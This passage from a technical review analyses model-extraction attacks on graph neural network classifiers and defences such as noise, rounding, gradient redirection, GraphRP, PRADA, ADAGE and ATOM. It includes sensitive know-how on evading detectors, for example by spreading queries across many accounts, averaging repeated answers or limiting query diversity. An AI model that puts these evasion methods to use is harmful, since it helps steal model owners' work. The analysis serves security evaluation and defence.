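MSA-AUD loses only three points when the number of classes rises from six to 100, and nothing after the correction. NCI1 differs from the other datasets, but it also has by far the most seeds per class. Zhu and colleagues call the improvement there relatively modest, though the share of compounds on which the surrogate and target disagree falls from 14.3% to 5.0%, a reduction of about two-thirds and slightly more than on COIL-DEL. With few classes, careful queries can still remove most of the remaining errors, which matters to an attacker who needs the copy to be reliable near the decision boundary.

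The effect of the query budget depends on how much real data the attacker has. Podhajski and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of unlabelled nodes, so diversity helps most when queries are few. With ten queries to a GAT target on Cora, K-means added 13 points of fidelity for a GCN surrogate, 5 for GIN and 4 for GraphSAGE. In their tests on CS, K-means lost its advantage in covering every class as the budget grew, because random selection then covered them all too.

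Zhu and colleagues' attacker, by contrast, has many queries but few real graphs. Random choice adds no variety once there are no new graphs to choose from, so mixing becomes more useful as the attack goes on. MSA-AU and MSA-AUD produced similar fidelity in the early rounds, but MSA-AUD's was clearly higher later, as would be expected if MSA-AU's queries had become repetitive.

The weaker attacks made most of their improvement in the first four rounds. With GraphSAGE, every attack gained more than 20 points in those rounds. T-RND gained only 23.7 points in total on COIL-DEL, so at least 84% of its gain came from the first fifth of its synthetic queries. An attacker who paid for each query might well stop after four rounds, with 1,950 queries instead of 8,190, and would then get little benefit from mixing.

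It is less clear when uncertainty starts to help. MSA-AU and MSA-AUD both include the uncertainty edits, so their similar results in the early rounds don't show that those edits help that early. The poor results of entropy selection with 100 labels suggest that an early surrogate's uncertainty can be a poor basis for choosing queries. A direct test would be an attack that only mixes graphs at first and adds the uncertainty edits once the surrogate has improved.

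## Defences that change or withhold the answers

An attacker learns only from the service's answers, so the owner can try to make those answers less useful. But paying customers get the same answers. A defence that treats every query alike gives customers wrong predictions if it changes the predicted class. If it never changes the class, the attacker can ignore the scores and train on the class alone.

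Zhao and colleagues tested five such defences on whole-graph classifiers. Two add random noise to the class scores, with a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.20. A third returns only the most probable class, a fourth rounds the scores to two bits, and the fifth, gradient redirection, changes the scores to mislead the surrogate. The table gives fidelity on ENZYMES at a budget of 0.25.

| Attack | No defence | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.20 | Class only | Gradient redirection | Two-bit rounding |
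| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MEA0 | 92.2% | 88.9% | 86.9% | 91.1% | 90.9% | 16.7% |
| CEGA | 88.7% | 92.2% | 90.2% | 90.9% | 85.0% | 59.1% |
| Data-free, soft labels | 93.0% | 91.3% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 83.0% | 60.0% |
| Data-free, hard labels | 90.6% | 90.2% | 84.1% | 91.3% | 91.7% | 16.7% |
| DeFazio and Ramesh's attack | 84.6% | 85.6% | 83.0% | 86.1% | 85.6% | 16.5% |
| MEA1 | 29.4% | 28.1% | 24.4% | 32.4% | 29.6% | 3.1% |

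### Returning only the class

Returning only the predicted class doesn't change the classifier's accuracy for customers, but it removes the scores they need to rank results. A chemist who has 1,000 promising compounds and money to test 50 can no longer use the classifier to pick the 50 most likely to work.

On ENZYMES this defence had no visible effect. In a related test, Zhao and colleagues list MEA0, MEA1 and one of the data-free attacks as using only the predicted class. If that holds here, the defence can't have affected them, and their changes of −1.1, +3.0 and +0.7 points are variation between runs. The changes in the small-noise column are about the same size, so adding small noise shows no clear effect either.

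Withholding the scores can improve the copy. Zhao and colleagues ran MEA0 against three backbones on ten node-level graphs, and returning only the predicted class raised fidelity in at least 17 of the 30 combinations, by more than four points in 11 of them. The node-level version of MEA0 evidently trains on the scores, since withholding them changed the results. On RomanEmpire, the node-level graph with the lowest homophily, a GCN surrogate's fidelity to a GCN target rose from 63.1% to 71.6%. The researchers suggest that a GCN's scores are noisy on heterophilic graphs and that the surrogate does better without them. That doesn't explain CiteSeer, a homophilic graph where fidelity rose from 79.7% to 87.6%. Another possible reason is that fidelity counts only the predicted class, while a surrogate trained on the scores also has to match those of the other classes, of which RomanEmpire has 17.

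Publishing a model's scores doesn't necessarily protect it, because an attacker can always ignore them. The result mostly means that this attack used the scores badly.

Wen, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming*, report a modest benefit from withholding scores when the attacker queries with graphs unlike the owner's. Surrogates trained on scores averaged 74.4% accuracy across three datasets and three surrogate types, compared with 70.5% for those trained only on classes, even though the class-only attacker made twice as many queries.

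### Adding noise to the scores

Noise changes the predicted class only when the top two scores are close. If they differ by $d$ and each receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance that the runner-up overtakes the leader is

$$P = \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.20$, this is 36% for a gap of 0.1, 4% for a gap of 0.5 and practically zero for a gap of 2.

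Moderate noise therefore does customers little harm. On Cora, a check by Zhao and colleagues on a set of marker inputs suggests that noise of 0.20 changed about 6% of the predicted classes. Accuracy was still 79.2%, compared with 79.4% for an undefended target, because the target is often wrong on close calls and a change sometimes corrects a mistake. Raising the noise to 0.50 cut accuracy to 72.9%. But with moderate noise, the attacker also gets the right class in every clear case, which is enough to train a good surrogate.

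An attacker can also reduce the noise by repeating a query and averaging the answers. Averaging $m$ answers divides the noise's standard deviation by $\sqrt{m}$, so 16 queries reduce it from 0.20 to 0.05. An owner can prevent this by always adding the same noise to the same graph. However, the surrogate still averages over many similar graphs as it trains, which cancels out much of the noise.

### Returning wrong classes

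A service that returns only classes can add noise only by sometimes returning the wrong one. Zhu and colleagues tested this defence against their three attacks, apparently on COIL-DEL. With 20% noise, MSA-AUD's fidelity stayed above 50% on all three backbones. Fidelity was 66 to 72% without noise, so the noise lowered it by at most 22 points. Random guessing among 100 classes gives 1%, so the surrogate was still a substantial copy.

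Customers would lose about as much. Suppose the service replaces a fraction $r$ of its predictions with a different class chosen at random. With $C$ classes, a model whose accuracy was $a$ now has an accuracy of

$$a' = (1-r)\,a + \frac{r\,(1-a)}{C-1}$$

where the last term counts mistakes that the noise happens to correct. With $r = 0.2$, a classifier with 90% accuracy drops to 72% if there are 100 classes and to 74% if there are two. Random replacement costs customers more than noise in the scores because it hits confident predictions as often as doubtful ones.

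An attacker can also recover from wrong answers more easily than a customer who sends a molecule once, because the attacker can take the majority answer across similar queries. Zhu and colleagues' attack, MSA-AUD, sends each seed graph in 21 slightly different versions. If all 21 belonged to the same class on a two-class dataset, and each answer had a 20% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong only about once in 1,000 times. The real benefit is smaller, because MSA-AUD pushes its graphs towards the boundary between classes and some of them cross it.

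### Why rounding seemed to work

Two-bit rounding is the only defence in the ENZYMES table with a large effect, cutting MEA0 from 92.2% to 16.7%. On PROTEINS, the same rounding only cut MEA0 from 95.5% to 83.8%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the protection to rounding limiting the information in each answer. That is hard to reconcile with class-only output, which left MEA0 at 91.1% on ENZYMES. The name of one class out of six contains at most $\log_2 6 \approx 2.6$ bits, while six two-bit scores can contain up to 12.

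A likelier cause is that rounding creates ties, and the ties change the predicted class. This is an inference, but a small example shows how it could happen. Suppose the target is very unsure about a protein and the service rounds each probability to the nearest quarter:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 | Class 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before rounding | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
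| After rounding | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The target predicts class 5, but rounding leaves all six classes tied. Programs commonly break ties by taking the first class, so the attacker and the customer would both read the answer as class 1. (Rounding to thirds leaves classes 2, 4 and 5 tied, and the answer becomes class 2.) The ENZYMES target classifies only 24.8% of proteins correctly, so its probabilities may well be this flat. A surrogate trained on such answers would predict class 1 almost every time. If the target predicted all six classes equally often, the surrogate would agree with it on a sixth of the proteins (16.7%).

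The differences between attacks support this explanation. MEA0 and the hard-label data-free attack, which train on the predicted class, both fell to 16.7%. CEGA and the soft-label data-free attack, which train on the rounded scores, kept about 60%. If the missing detail were the problem, the attacks that use that detail should have suffered most. Rounded scores can still rule out some classes when the top ones tie. On PROTEINS, the two class-based attacks lost between 11 and 12 points and the two score-based ones about 2.5. PROTEINS suffers less overall, probably because it has only two classes, and scores rounded to quarters then tie only when the larger probability is below 0.625.

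Accuracy on node-level graphs is even stronger evidence:

| Dataset | Undefended | Class only | Two-bit rounding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 79.4% | 79.6% | 73.3% |
| CiteSeer | 67.8% | 68.8% | 53.9% |

Rounding the scores can lower accuracy only by changing the top class, so it must have done so on many papers. Customers of the CiteSeer model would lose about 14 points of accuracy. In a separate run on Cora, rounding to one bit did less damage than rounding to two, with 77.5% accuracy compared with 72.8%. Ties can explain this too, because probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20 both round to 0.25 in steps of a quarter, but to 0.5 and 0 in steps of a half.

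Zhao and colleagues also tested rounding on link prediction, where the model decides whether two papers in Cora should be linked. Five of the eleven attacks had the same fidelity, 28.9%, which is also the share of real links in the test set. The five surrogates appear to give the same answer for every pair. Two of them train on scores, however, so the distinction between score-based and class-based attacks is less clear on this task.

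A simple experiment could settle the question by rounding the scores as before but breaking every tie in favour of the original top class. If ties are the cause, MEA0's fidelity on ENZYMES should return to around 90%. Customers would also get the right class again, which would mean that the protection came largely from giving wrong answers. Even without this change, an attacker can notice tied scores and exclude those graphs from training.

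### Gradient redirection

Random noise in the answers pushes a surrogate in random directions, so the pushes partly cancel. With gradient redirection, the owner instead changes each answer so that training on it moves the surrogate in a harmful direction. When a surrogate with class probabilities $q$ trains on an answer $y$ with cross-entropy, the gradient for its raw class scores is $q - y$, and training moves each score against its gradient. The owner controls $y$, so they can influence every training step. But they can't see the attacker's surrogate, so they have to work out the most harmful change on a stand-in model.

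Suppose the surrogate's probabilities are (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) and the service's unaltered answer is (0.60, 0.30, 0.10). The gradient for class 1 is −0.10, so training raises the surrogate's score for that class. If the service instead returns (0.45, 0.44, 0.11), class 1 still has the highest probability, but its gradient is now +0.05 and training lowers the score. The alteration doesn't affect an attacker who keeps only the predicted class, because the surrogate then trains on (1, 0, 0) and the gradient is −0.50.

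The ENZYMES results fit this reasoning. The two attacks that train on scores lost 3.7 and 10 points, while MEA0 and the hard-label data-free attack hardly changed. Results on other tasks vary widely. Zhao and colleagues found that redirection cut MEA0's fidelity from 95.3% to 70.9% on link prediction and from 63.1% to 57.5% on RomanEmpire. It made no difference on Cora and raised fidelity from 87.5% to 92.8% on AmazonRatings.

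Redirection did not reduce accuracy for customers on Cora and CiteSeer. On Photo, the network of products, the model protected by redirection was only 66.6% accurate, against 95.5% for class-only output. But the small-noise version also reached just 89.1% on Photo, although such weak noise should barely reduce accuracy. The underlying target models probably differed between these runs, so it is unclear how much of the loss on Photo comes from the defence.

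### Model reprogramming

Wen and colleagues try to escape the conflict between owner and customer by changing the answers only for graphs that look unlike the owner's data. Their defence, GraphRP, appeared in August 2026. Model reprogramming normally adapts a finished model to a new task by learning a small addition to its input while the model's weights stay fixed. GraphRP uses the same idea to make a model perform badly on suspicious queries, with additions inside the network:

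1. Summarise the structure of the query graph $G$ in a vector. The vector contains eight eigenvalues of the Laplacian, four statistics on the number of links per node, the graph's diameter, its average clustering coefficient and its density, all scaled so that the vector has length 1.
2. Measure the squared distance $d(G)$ from this vector to the nearest of five prototypes, which K-means computes from the owner's training graphs.
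3. Convert the distance into a gate $\alpha(G)$ between 0 and 1.
4. At each layer $l$, add a learned vector $\delta^{(l)}$ to every node's vector, in proportion to the gate.

In symbols, with $h_v^{(l)}$ as node $v$'s vector at layer $l$,

$$\alpha(G) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(d(G)-\tau)}},\qquad \tilde{h}_v^{(l)} = h_v^{(l)} + \alpha(G)\,\lambda\tanh\big(\delta^{(l)}\big)$$

where $\gamma = 10$ and $\lambda$ limits the size of the addition. The threshold $\tau$ starts at the distance that 95% of the owner's graphs fall within, and training then adjusts it. With $\tau = 0.5$, a graph that matches a prototype gets a gate of 0.007, and a graph at distance 1 gets 0.993. With $\tau = 0.1$, even a perfect match gets 0.27. The summary vectors have no negative entries, so distances can't exceed 2, and graphs from a single dataset are probably much closer together than that. Unless training raises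 the threshold a good deal, some distortion will reach ordinary customers.

To learn the additions, the owner needs their own labelled graphs and a second set of graphs to stand in for attack queries. Training rewards correct predictions on the owner's graphs. On the stand-ins, it minimises

$$\max\big(0,\ \mu - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T(G)\,\|\,T^R(G))\big)$$

where $T(G)$ is the original answer, $T^R(G)$ is the altered one and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart they are. This pushes the two answers apart until the difference reaches $\mu$. A further term keeps the prototypes close to the owner's graphs.

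Wen and colleagues measured the surrogate's accuracy, not its fidelity. Their attacker queries with graphs from outside the owner's data. It makes 10 times as many queries as the owner had training graphs, or 20 times as many when the service returns only classes. The table shows averages over MUTAG (a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations), ENZYMES and NCI1, with three types of surrogate for each. Prediction poisoning is an older method that computes harmful changes separately for every query, and MeCo is an older defence based on contrastive learning.

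| Defence | Surrogate's accuracy | Customer's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74.4% | 81.8% |
| Class only | 70.5% | 81.8% |
| Random noise | 70.2% | 79.4% |
| Prediction poisoning | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| Gradient redirection | 69.9% | 79.4% |
| MeCo | 66.7% | 79.1% |
| GraphRP | 60.9% | 79.8% |

Class-only output works about as well here as noise, poisoning and redirection, and it doesn't reduce accuracy for customers. GraphRP works much better than any of them. On average, it lowers the surrogate's accuracy by 13.5 points and the accuracy customers get by two. The loss for customers is largest on NCI1, where accuracy falls from 84.5% to 81.6%, although Wen and colleagues describe it as less than 2%. GraphRP is also fast. Their timing test took 56 seconds with GraphRP, 52 with no defence and 432 with prediction poisoning.

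These accuracy figures are for customers whose graphs resemble the owner's training data. A chemist who queries an unusual new molecule could trigger the gate and receive a deliberately distorted answer, and new molecules are a common reason for using such a service.

Wen and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much worse the surrogate's loss must be than the target's on customers' graphs. Leaving out its assumptions, the bound is

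$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha(G)^2\,\tilde{\delta}^{\top} I(G)\,\tilde{\delta}\Big] - 2M\cdot\mathrm{TV}$$

Here $\tilde{\delta}$ is the addition, $I(G)$ measures how strongly the output reacts to it, $M$ is the largest possible loss, and TV is a distance between 0 and 1 that measures how much attackers' graphs differ from customers'. The first term approximates part of a loss, so it can't exceed $M$, and the bound is positive only if TV is below 0.5. But Wen and colleagues report that the gate rates a random attack query as more suspicious than a random customer's query more than 91% of the time. This implies a TV of at least 0.57, so the bound is negative in these experiments and guarantees nothing. Separating attackers from customers more accurately would require an even larger TV, which lowers the bound further.

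GraphRP's effectiveness against attackers who know about it is less certain. In one test on MUTAG, the attack used a generator trained to imitate the structure of the owner's graphs, and the surrogate's accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 61.5%. Another table in the same paper gives accuracies of 50 to 67% for adaptive attacks on the same dataset, depending on the type of surrogate. Each type did worse than in the ordinary attack, so those adaptive attacks can't have tested the defence very hard. When 10% of the queries were graphs from the owner's data, accuracy rose to 63.6%.

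The additions may also be easier to undo than they look. In a network with mean pooling, adding one vector to every node at the last layer shifts the pooled vector by the same vector. The class scores then shift by the same constants for all graphs with a gate near 1, and an attacker with a few correctly labelled graphs could estimate those constants and subtract them. Additions at earlier layers go through further message passing, so their effect varies more from graph to graph.

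Zhu and colleagues' attacks would be a harder test for GraphRP, because they start from real graphs and change them very little. GraphRP's gate depends only on a graph's structure, and on COIL-DEL most of MSA-AD's queries have the same edges as real graphs but different node features. Such a query would get the same gate as the real graph it came from, so GraphRP could distort the attacker's answer only by also distorting the answer to a customer who sent that real graph.

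## Defences that watch the queries

GraphRP bases its distortion on one query graph at a time. A provider that logs each account's queries can also examine them together. If an account sends 1,260 graphs to a protein classifier, the provider can check how similar the graphs are to one another, whether their numbers of links and triangles are normal for proteins, what order they arrived in, and how much of the known range of proteins they cover. The provider can then block the account, charge it more or give it worse answers.

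Honest customers are hard to tell from attackers because they produce the same query patterns. A chemist who tests fifty small variations on one molecule sends nearly identical queries, much as MSA-AD does, and one who screens a library of unrelated compounds sends queries as varied as those of an attacker who picks them for diversity.

### Distances between queries

PRADA, a defence that Juuti and colleagues proposed for image classifiers, monitors the distances between queries. For each new query, the provider records its distance from the nearest earlier query from the same account with the same predicted class. Juuti and colleagues assume that an honest customer's distances roughly follow a normal distribution. The provider checks this with the Shapiro–Wilk test, whose result is close to 1 for normally distributed data, and raises an alarm when the result falls below a threshold.

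Synthetic queries tend to fail such a test. Suppose an attacker's 60 real proteins are typically 10 units apart, and each of the 1,200 edited ones is about 1 unit from its seed. Nearly all the distances are then close to 1 and a few are near 10, so they don't form a bell curve.

These defences can also flag honest queries to a graph model. In GraphIP-Bench, a defence modelled on PRADA cut accuracy on Cora to 40.2%, whereas Zhao and colleagues got 79.4% from an undefended target. If the defence changed only the answers to queries it flagged, it must have flagged at least 39% of ordinary test papers.

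PRADA also misses most attackers. In *ATOM*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran it on simulated accounts that queried node classifiers, and it caught only 13 to 19% of the attackers. Their scores imply that only 9 to 21% of the accounts it flagged were attackers. They blame its assumption of a normal distribution, which they consider unrealistic. An attacker who knows about the test could also add filler queries until the distances between queries fit that distribution, though this would require a larger query budget.

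### Wrong answers to uncertain queries

Adaptive misinformation, which Kariyappa and Qureshi proposed for image classifiers in 2020, relies on the target's confidence. The idea is that attackers lack data like the owner's, so their queries look strange to the model and get low-confidence predictions. The owner trains a second model $\hat{f}$ to give wrong answers and mixes its output with that of the real model $f$:

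$$y' = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,\hat{f}(x),\qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{\nu(p_{\max}-\theta)}}$$

Here $p_{\max}$ is the real model's highest class probability, $\theta$ is a threshold and $\nu$ sets how abruptly the defence switches on. With $\theta = 0.7$ and $\nu = 20$, a prediction made with 95% confidence contains less than 1% misinformation, while one made with 55% confidence is about 95% misinformation.

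Adaptive misinformation should hurt MSA-AU more than most attacks, because once the surrogate resembles the target, the two will often be unsure about the same graphs. But customers who submit difficult graphs get false answers too. In GraphIP-Bench, the defence lowered accuracy throughout. The benchmark's ENZYMES target is a weak classifier and would probably be unsure about most proteins, so its owner would be giving false answers to nearly everyone.

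### Recognising synthetic graphs

Zhu and colleagues designed their attacks to avoid detection. For each attack, the table shows the average difference they measured between a generated graph and the original.

| Method | Degree distribution | Clustering coefficient | Number of cliques | Node connectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random graphs | 0.139 | 0.133 | 32.8 | 3.93 |
| MSA-AU | 0.026 | 0.019 | 1.7 | 0.21 |
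| MSA-AUD | 0.023 | 0.018 | 1.5 | 0.17 |
| MSA-AD | 0.00002 | 0.00005 | 0.02 | 0.0008 |

(A clique is a group of nodes that all have links to one another. Node connectivity is the number of nodes that one would have to remove to separate two others, averaged over pairs.)

By these measures, the three purpose-built attacks are much harder to spot than random graphs. However, the provider doesn't have the original graphs and can only compare a query with real graphs in general, so detection depends on how the changes compare with natural variation. MSA-AU's change of about four triangles per graph, for example, could easily be within the normal range.

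Zhu and colleagues also tried a detector for generated graphs on their queries, and it scored roughly 0.50 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. This is weak evidence that edited graphs are undetectable, because the detector was meant for graphs that generative models build from scratch, whereas these attacks edit real ones. A much fairer test would be for the classifier's owner to run MSA-AU against it and train a detector on the graphs the attack produces.

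Comparing an account's queries with each other may work even better. Few honest customers would send 21 pictures whose graphs have exactly the same edges, as MSA-AD usually does on COIL-DEL. The check would be less useful for molecules, because chemists often test compounds that share a skeleton.

An attacker with enough real graphs can avoid the problem altogether, and small sets of real queries have gone undetected in tests.

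### Counting communities

Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2025), in *ADAGE*, based their defence for node classifiers on the idea that an attacker who wants to copy the whole model has to send queries that cover all of it. They first tested this idea on ACM, a network of 3,025 papers, by comparing an attacker who queried random nodes with one who queried similar nodes. The random queries produced the better copy, whether the service returned soft labels, embeddings or positions on a map.

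ADAGE measures diversity through communities, which are groups of nodes with many links among themselves and few to the rest of the graph:

1. Before opening the service, the owner finds $K$ communities in the training graph and averages the embeddings in each one to get its centre.
2. When a query arrives, the owner computes its embedding and assigns it to the community with the nearest centre.
3. The owner adds that community to the account's set $I$ and computes the share covered so far, $\tau = |I|/K$.
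4. The owner distorts the answer by an amount that depends on $\tau$.

If the service returns class probabilities, the owner swaps the top class's probability with that of a randomly chosen class, with probability $\rho$. If it returns embeddings, the owner adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The two penalties are

$$\rho = \frac{1}{1+e^{\eta(1-2\tau)}},\qquad \sigma = \lambda\left(e^{\ln(\alpha/\lambda)\,\tau/\beta}-1\right)$$

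Xu and colleagues use $\eta = 10$, $\lambda = 10^{-6}$ and $\alpha = 1$. The parameter $\beta$ is the coverage at which the noise reaches $\alpha$, and for ACM it is 40%. With those settings, the penalties grow very steeply:

| Communities covered | Chance of a swap | Noise on embeddings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.03% | 0.00003 |
| 20% | 0.2% | 0.001 |
| 40% | 12% | 1 |
| 50% | 50% | 32 |
| 60% | 88% | 1,000 |

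The defence has little effect on an account that queries only one part of the graph, but an account whose queries cover most of the graph gets almost nothing useful.

### What ADAGE achieved

Xu and colleagues trained each target on 20% of a graph's nodes and gave another 30% to the attacker, who queried up to a quarter of that 30%. The table gives the accuracies for a GAT target that returns probabilities, with a GAT surrogate. Each customer in the last column asked about a single community.

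| Dataset | Target | Surrogate, no defence | Surrogate, ADAGE | Customers, ADAGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACM | 90.0% | 88.5% | 36.9% | 87–89% |
| DBLP | 76.3% | 74.1% | 28.4% | 74–76% |
| Pubmed | 83.1% | 83.8% | 39.6% | 79–82% |
| Citeseer | 81.9% | 80.5% | 30.6% | 80–82% |
| Amazon | 91.4% | 91.1% | 40.6% | 87–90% |
| Coauthor | 94.2% | 92.8% | 55.2% | 91–93% |

A fixed amount of noise cannot degrade the attacker's surrogate without also degrading the results customers get. In a comparison on ACM, the surrogate still scored 87.5% under weak noise. Strong noise cut that to 36.3% but left customers with 37.0%. ADAGE held the surrogate to 36.9% while customers got 88.7%, and it added at most 3.4% to the running time.

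The results are surprisingly strong given the formula. On ACM the attacker sends 226 queries and the owner uses 300 communities. Even if every query fell in a new community, the formula would swap only about 76 labels, or a third, and only about one in the first half of the attack. A surrogate trained with two-thirds of its labels unchanged should do much better than 37%, which is little more than guessing among ACM's three classes. The figures would make more sense if the experiments applied the final penalty to every answer. If so, an attacker who sends queries one at a time and discards the late answers would do considerably better than the table suggests.

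Attacks with few queries could also evade the defence. Podhajski and colleagues' attack needs about 100 queries, each chosen from a different cluster of nodes. If each query also fell in a different one of 300 communities, the attack would cover only 33% of the communities, and its last answer would have a 3% chance of being swapped. With 150 communities, the number Xu and colleagues use for DBLP and Amazon, that chance would be 97%. The number of communities, $K$, therefore matters much more for small attacks than for the large ones Xu and colleagues tested.

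On ACM, it is also unclear how much ADAGE measures the diversity of queries rather than just their number. The training graph has about 605 nodes, so 300 communities average about two nodes each. Almost any new query is therefore likely to add a community, which makes the defence work much like a soft limit on the number of different nodes an account can query.

### Broad customers and careful attackers

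The customers in these tests had narrow interests. Xu and colleagues argue that this is normal, for example when an advertiser wants to reach one group of users. They also tested customers who asked about several communities. With a GAT target that returns probabilities, accuracy on ACM was 88.7% for one community, 88.1% for three and 86.8% for five.

Those communities seem to be larger than the 300 that ADAGE counts, because a customer who queried only one of them covered about 20% of the 300. A customer with twice that coverage would face a 12% chance of a swap, and one with three times as much would get mostly wrong answers. Xu and colleagues accept that honest users with diverse queries may suffer larger penalties, but say such users are rare. That may be true of advertisers, but it seems less likely for a drug company, which might pay for a classifier to screen a varied library.

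The share covered also never goes down, so a customer who moves to a new project every few months will slowly use up the allowance. After that, even a query about the first project may get a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues describe a gentler measure that gives little weight to a stray query in a large community, but their main experiments use the simple count.

An attacker who knows about ADAGE can try to avoid its penalty by querying only a few communities. Xu and colleagues tested this on ACM with an attacker who knew the communities perfectly and a target that returned embeddings. The surrogate reached 55.2% accuracy, compared with 32.0% for an ordinary attacker and 87.3% without the defence. Its accuracy stayed below the undefended level because the queries were too similar for it to learn about the rest of the graph. This is the best evidence that diverse queries can give an attacker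 away and that limiting their diversity makes the surrogate less accurate.

Repeating each query and averaging the answers was less effective, and up to 200 repetitions made almost no difference. With 2,000 repetitions, the surrogate came within about 14 points of the undefended result when the target returned embeddings, but this would take 452,000 queries for 226 nodes.

Xu and colleagues tested ADAGE on node classification and link prediction, but not on graph classification. A graph classifier has no single training graph to divide into communities, though an owner could cluster the pooled vectors of the training graphs instead. Zhu and colleagues' attacks might then go unnoticed, because all 1,260 queries on ENZYMES could fall into not many more clusters than there are seeds. A distance test like PRADA should be more likely to detect them, because it responds to near copies. An owner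 would probably need both a coverage test for attackers with plenty of real data and a distance test for those who have to generate many queries from a few graphs.

### The order of the queries

Cheng and colleagues' detector, ATOM, uses the order in which queries arrive. It covers node classifiers in the transductive setting, where a query only specifies a node. ATOM represents each query by the average embedding of the node and its neighbours, multiplied by a factor that increases with the node's core number, so nodes in dense parts of the graph get larger vectors. A node's core number is the largest $k$ for which it belongs to a group of nodes that each have at least $k$ links within the group. In a triangle with an extra node attached by one link, the triangle's nodes have core number 2 and the extra node has core number 1.

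ATOM also computes the change from each query to the next. A recurrent network, which updates a running summary after every query, takes both the vectors and the changes as input. A decision rule trained by reinforcement learning then labels the account as honest or not. Removing the core numbers lowered ATOM's score the most, from 86.9 to 67.9 on Cora, while replacing the modified recurrent network with a standard one lowered it only to 80.6.

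The score is F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of flagged accounts that are attackers, with recall $R$, the share of attackers that ATOM flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The table shows how it changes as ATOM sees more of each account's queries.

| Dataset | First 25% | First 50% | First 75% | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 27.1 | 45.3 | 77.5 | 86.9 |
| Citeseer | 34.6 | 40.3 | 60.5 | 78.9 |
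| Pubmed | 25.5 | 35.5 | 71.9 | 83.2 |
| Cornell | 28.1 | 49.2 | 69.3 | 89.7 |
| Wisconsin | 34.9 | 49.8 | 74.1 | 81.5 |

(Cornell and Wisconsin are small networks of web pages.)

These final scores are far above PRADA's 11 to 19, but ATOM becomes reliable too late to prevent much, because the attacker has most of the answers by then. After half the queries, its score on all five graphs is still below the 66.7 that flagging every account would get if half were attackers.

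The simulated customers are a bigger weakness. Cheng and colleagues generated all the accounts with three methods for choosing informative nodes. They generally called an account an attacker if it sent many queries and its surrogate's fidelity exceeded 0.65, and legitimate if it sent few queries or its fidelity was below 0.2. The legitimate accounts are therefore short or failed attacks. A detector could do well on this test just by counting queries, which would also explain the low early scores, since the first quarter of a long attack looks like a short one. Cheng and colleagues did not compare ATOM with a simple count, and they leave real query logs to future work.

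Even ATOM's final scores would be hard to use if attackers were rare, because most flagged accounts would be honest. On Cora, ATOM's recall is 93.7%, and its F1 score implies a precision of about 81%. If half the test accounts were attackers, it wrongly flagged about 22% of the honest ones. At those rates, on a service with 100,000 accounts, 100 of them attackers, ATOM would catch about 94 attackers and wrongly flag about 22,000 honest customers.

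### Several accounts, limits and prices

PRADA, ADAGE and ATOM all keep a separate record for each account, so an attacker can spread queries across several accounts. If the 226 ACM queries were split among 20 accounts, each would have 11 or 12 and cover at most 4% of the communities. The chance of a swap would then be about 0.01%.

For services that return embeddings, Xu and colleagues give each account its own version of the embeddings, for example with the numbers in a different order, so that answers from different accounts are hard to combine. This hardly affects a customer who uses one account. An attacker who uses two accounts has to send many of the same nodes from both and learn to translate one version into the other. The table shows the defence's results on ACM when the attacker queried 80% of the available nodes.

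| Accounts | Surrogate's accuracy | Computing time for the translation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 53.8% | 0.9 hours |
| 5 | 59.5% | 2.1 hours |
| 10 | 66.8% | 4.3 hours |
| 20 | 70.7% | 6.2 hours |

Xu and colleagues conclude that this would deter attackers, because an attack with 20 accounts takes 1,107 times as much computing as training the model from scratch. But the attack takes six hours of computing, which implies that training takes only about 20 seconds. If a model was expensive to build, six hours is very little computing for a copy, even one that is 17 points less accurate than a copy taken from an undefended service.

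The trick doesn't work for class names, since a customer has to know which class is which. For labels and probabilities, Xu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, identity checks or proof of work, in which an account must solve a computing puzzle before getting an answer, with harder puzzles for queries that reveal more. Cheng and colleagues also leave coordinated accounts to future work, so there is little evidence on how well any of these defences would work against an attacker who uses a dozen accounts on a service that returns only classes.

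A plain rate limit has the same weakness. At 100 queries a day, MSA-AUD would take 13 days on ENZYMES with one account, or one day with 13. A strict lifetime limit of 100 queries would stop MSA-AUD, and StealGNN did badly when Podhajski and colleagues restricted it to 100 nodes. The limit wouldn't stop their own attack, which was designed for budgets of that size, and it would make the service useless to anyone with 1,000 compounds to screen.

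Higher prices would also burden honest customers. To make the 1,260 queries on ENZYMES cost $10,000, the owner would have to charge about $8 each, and an honest customer with 1,000 proteins would then pay $8,000. This could still work for a specialised model whose customers need only a few valuable predictions. If customers need thousands of cheap predictions, a price high enough to deter thieves would probably drive those customers away too.

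## Proving that a model was copied

A thief who gets past the limits and detectors may sell the copy as a competing service. The owner can query that service and try to show that it runs a surrogate of their model. *GROVE* (Waheed, Duddu and Asokan, 2024) describes three parties to such a dispute: an accuser who owns the target, a responder who owns the suspect model, and a trusted verifier who decides between them.

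The responder's natural defence is that they trained their model independently. Waheed and colleagues accept this defence even if the two models share an architecture and training data, as long as the responder did not use the target model's outputs. This matters for public datasets such as ENZYMES, on which anyone may train a classifier.

The owner can prove that a model was copied only after the theft, and must be able to query the suspect model to do so. The owner can query a copy that a competitor resells, but not one that a fraudster keeps on a private computer.

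### False positives and false negatives

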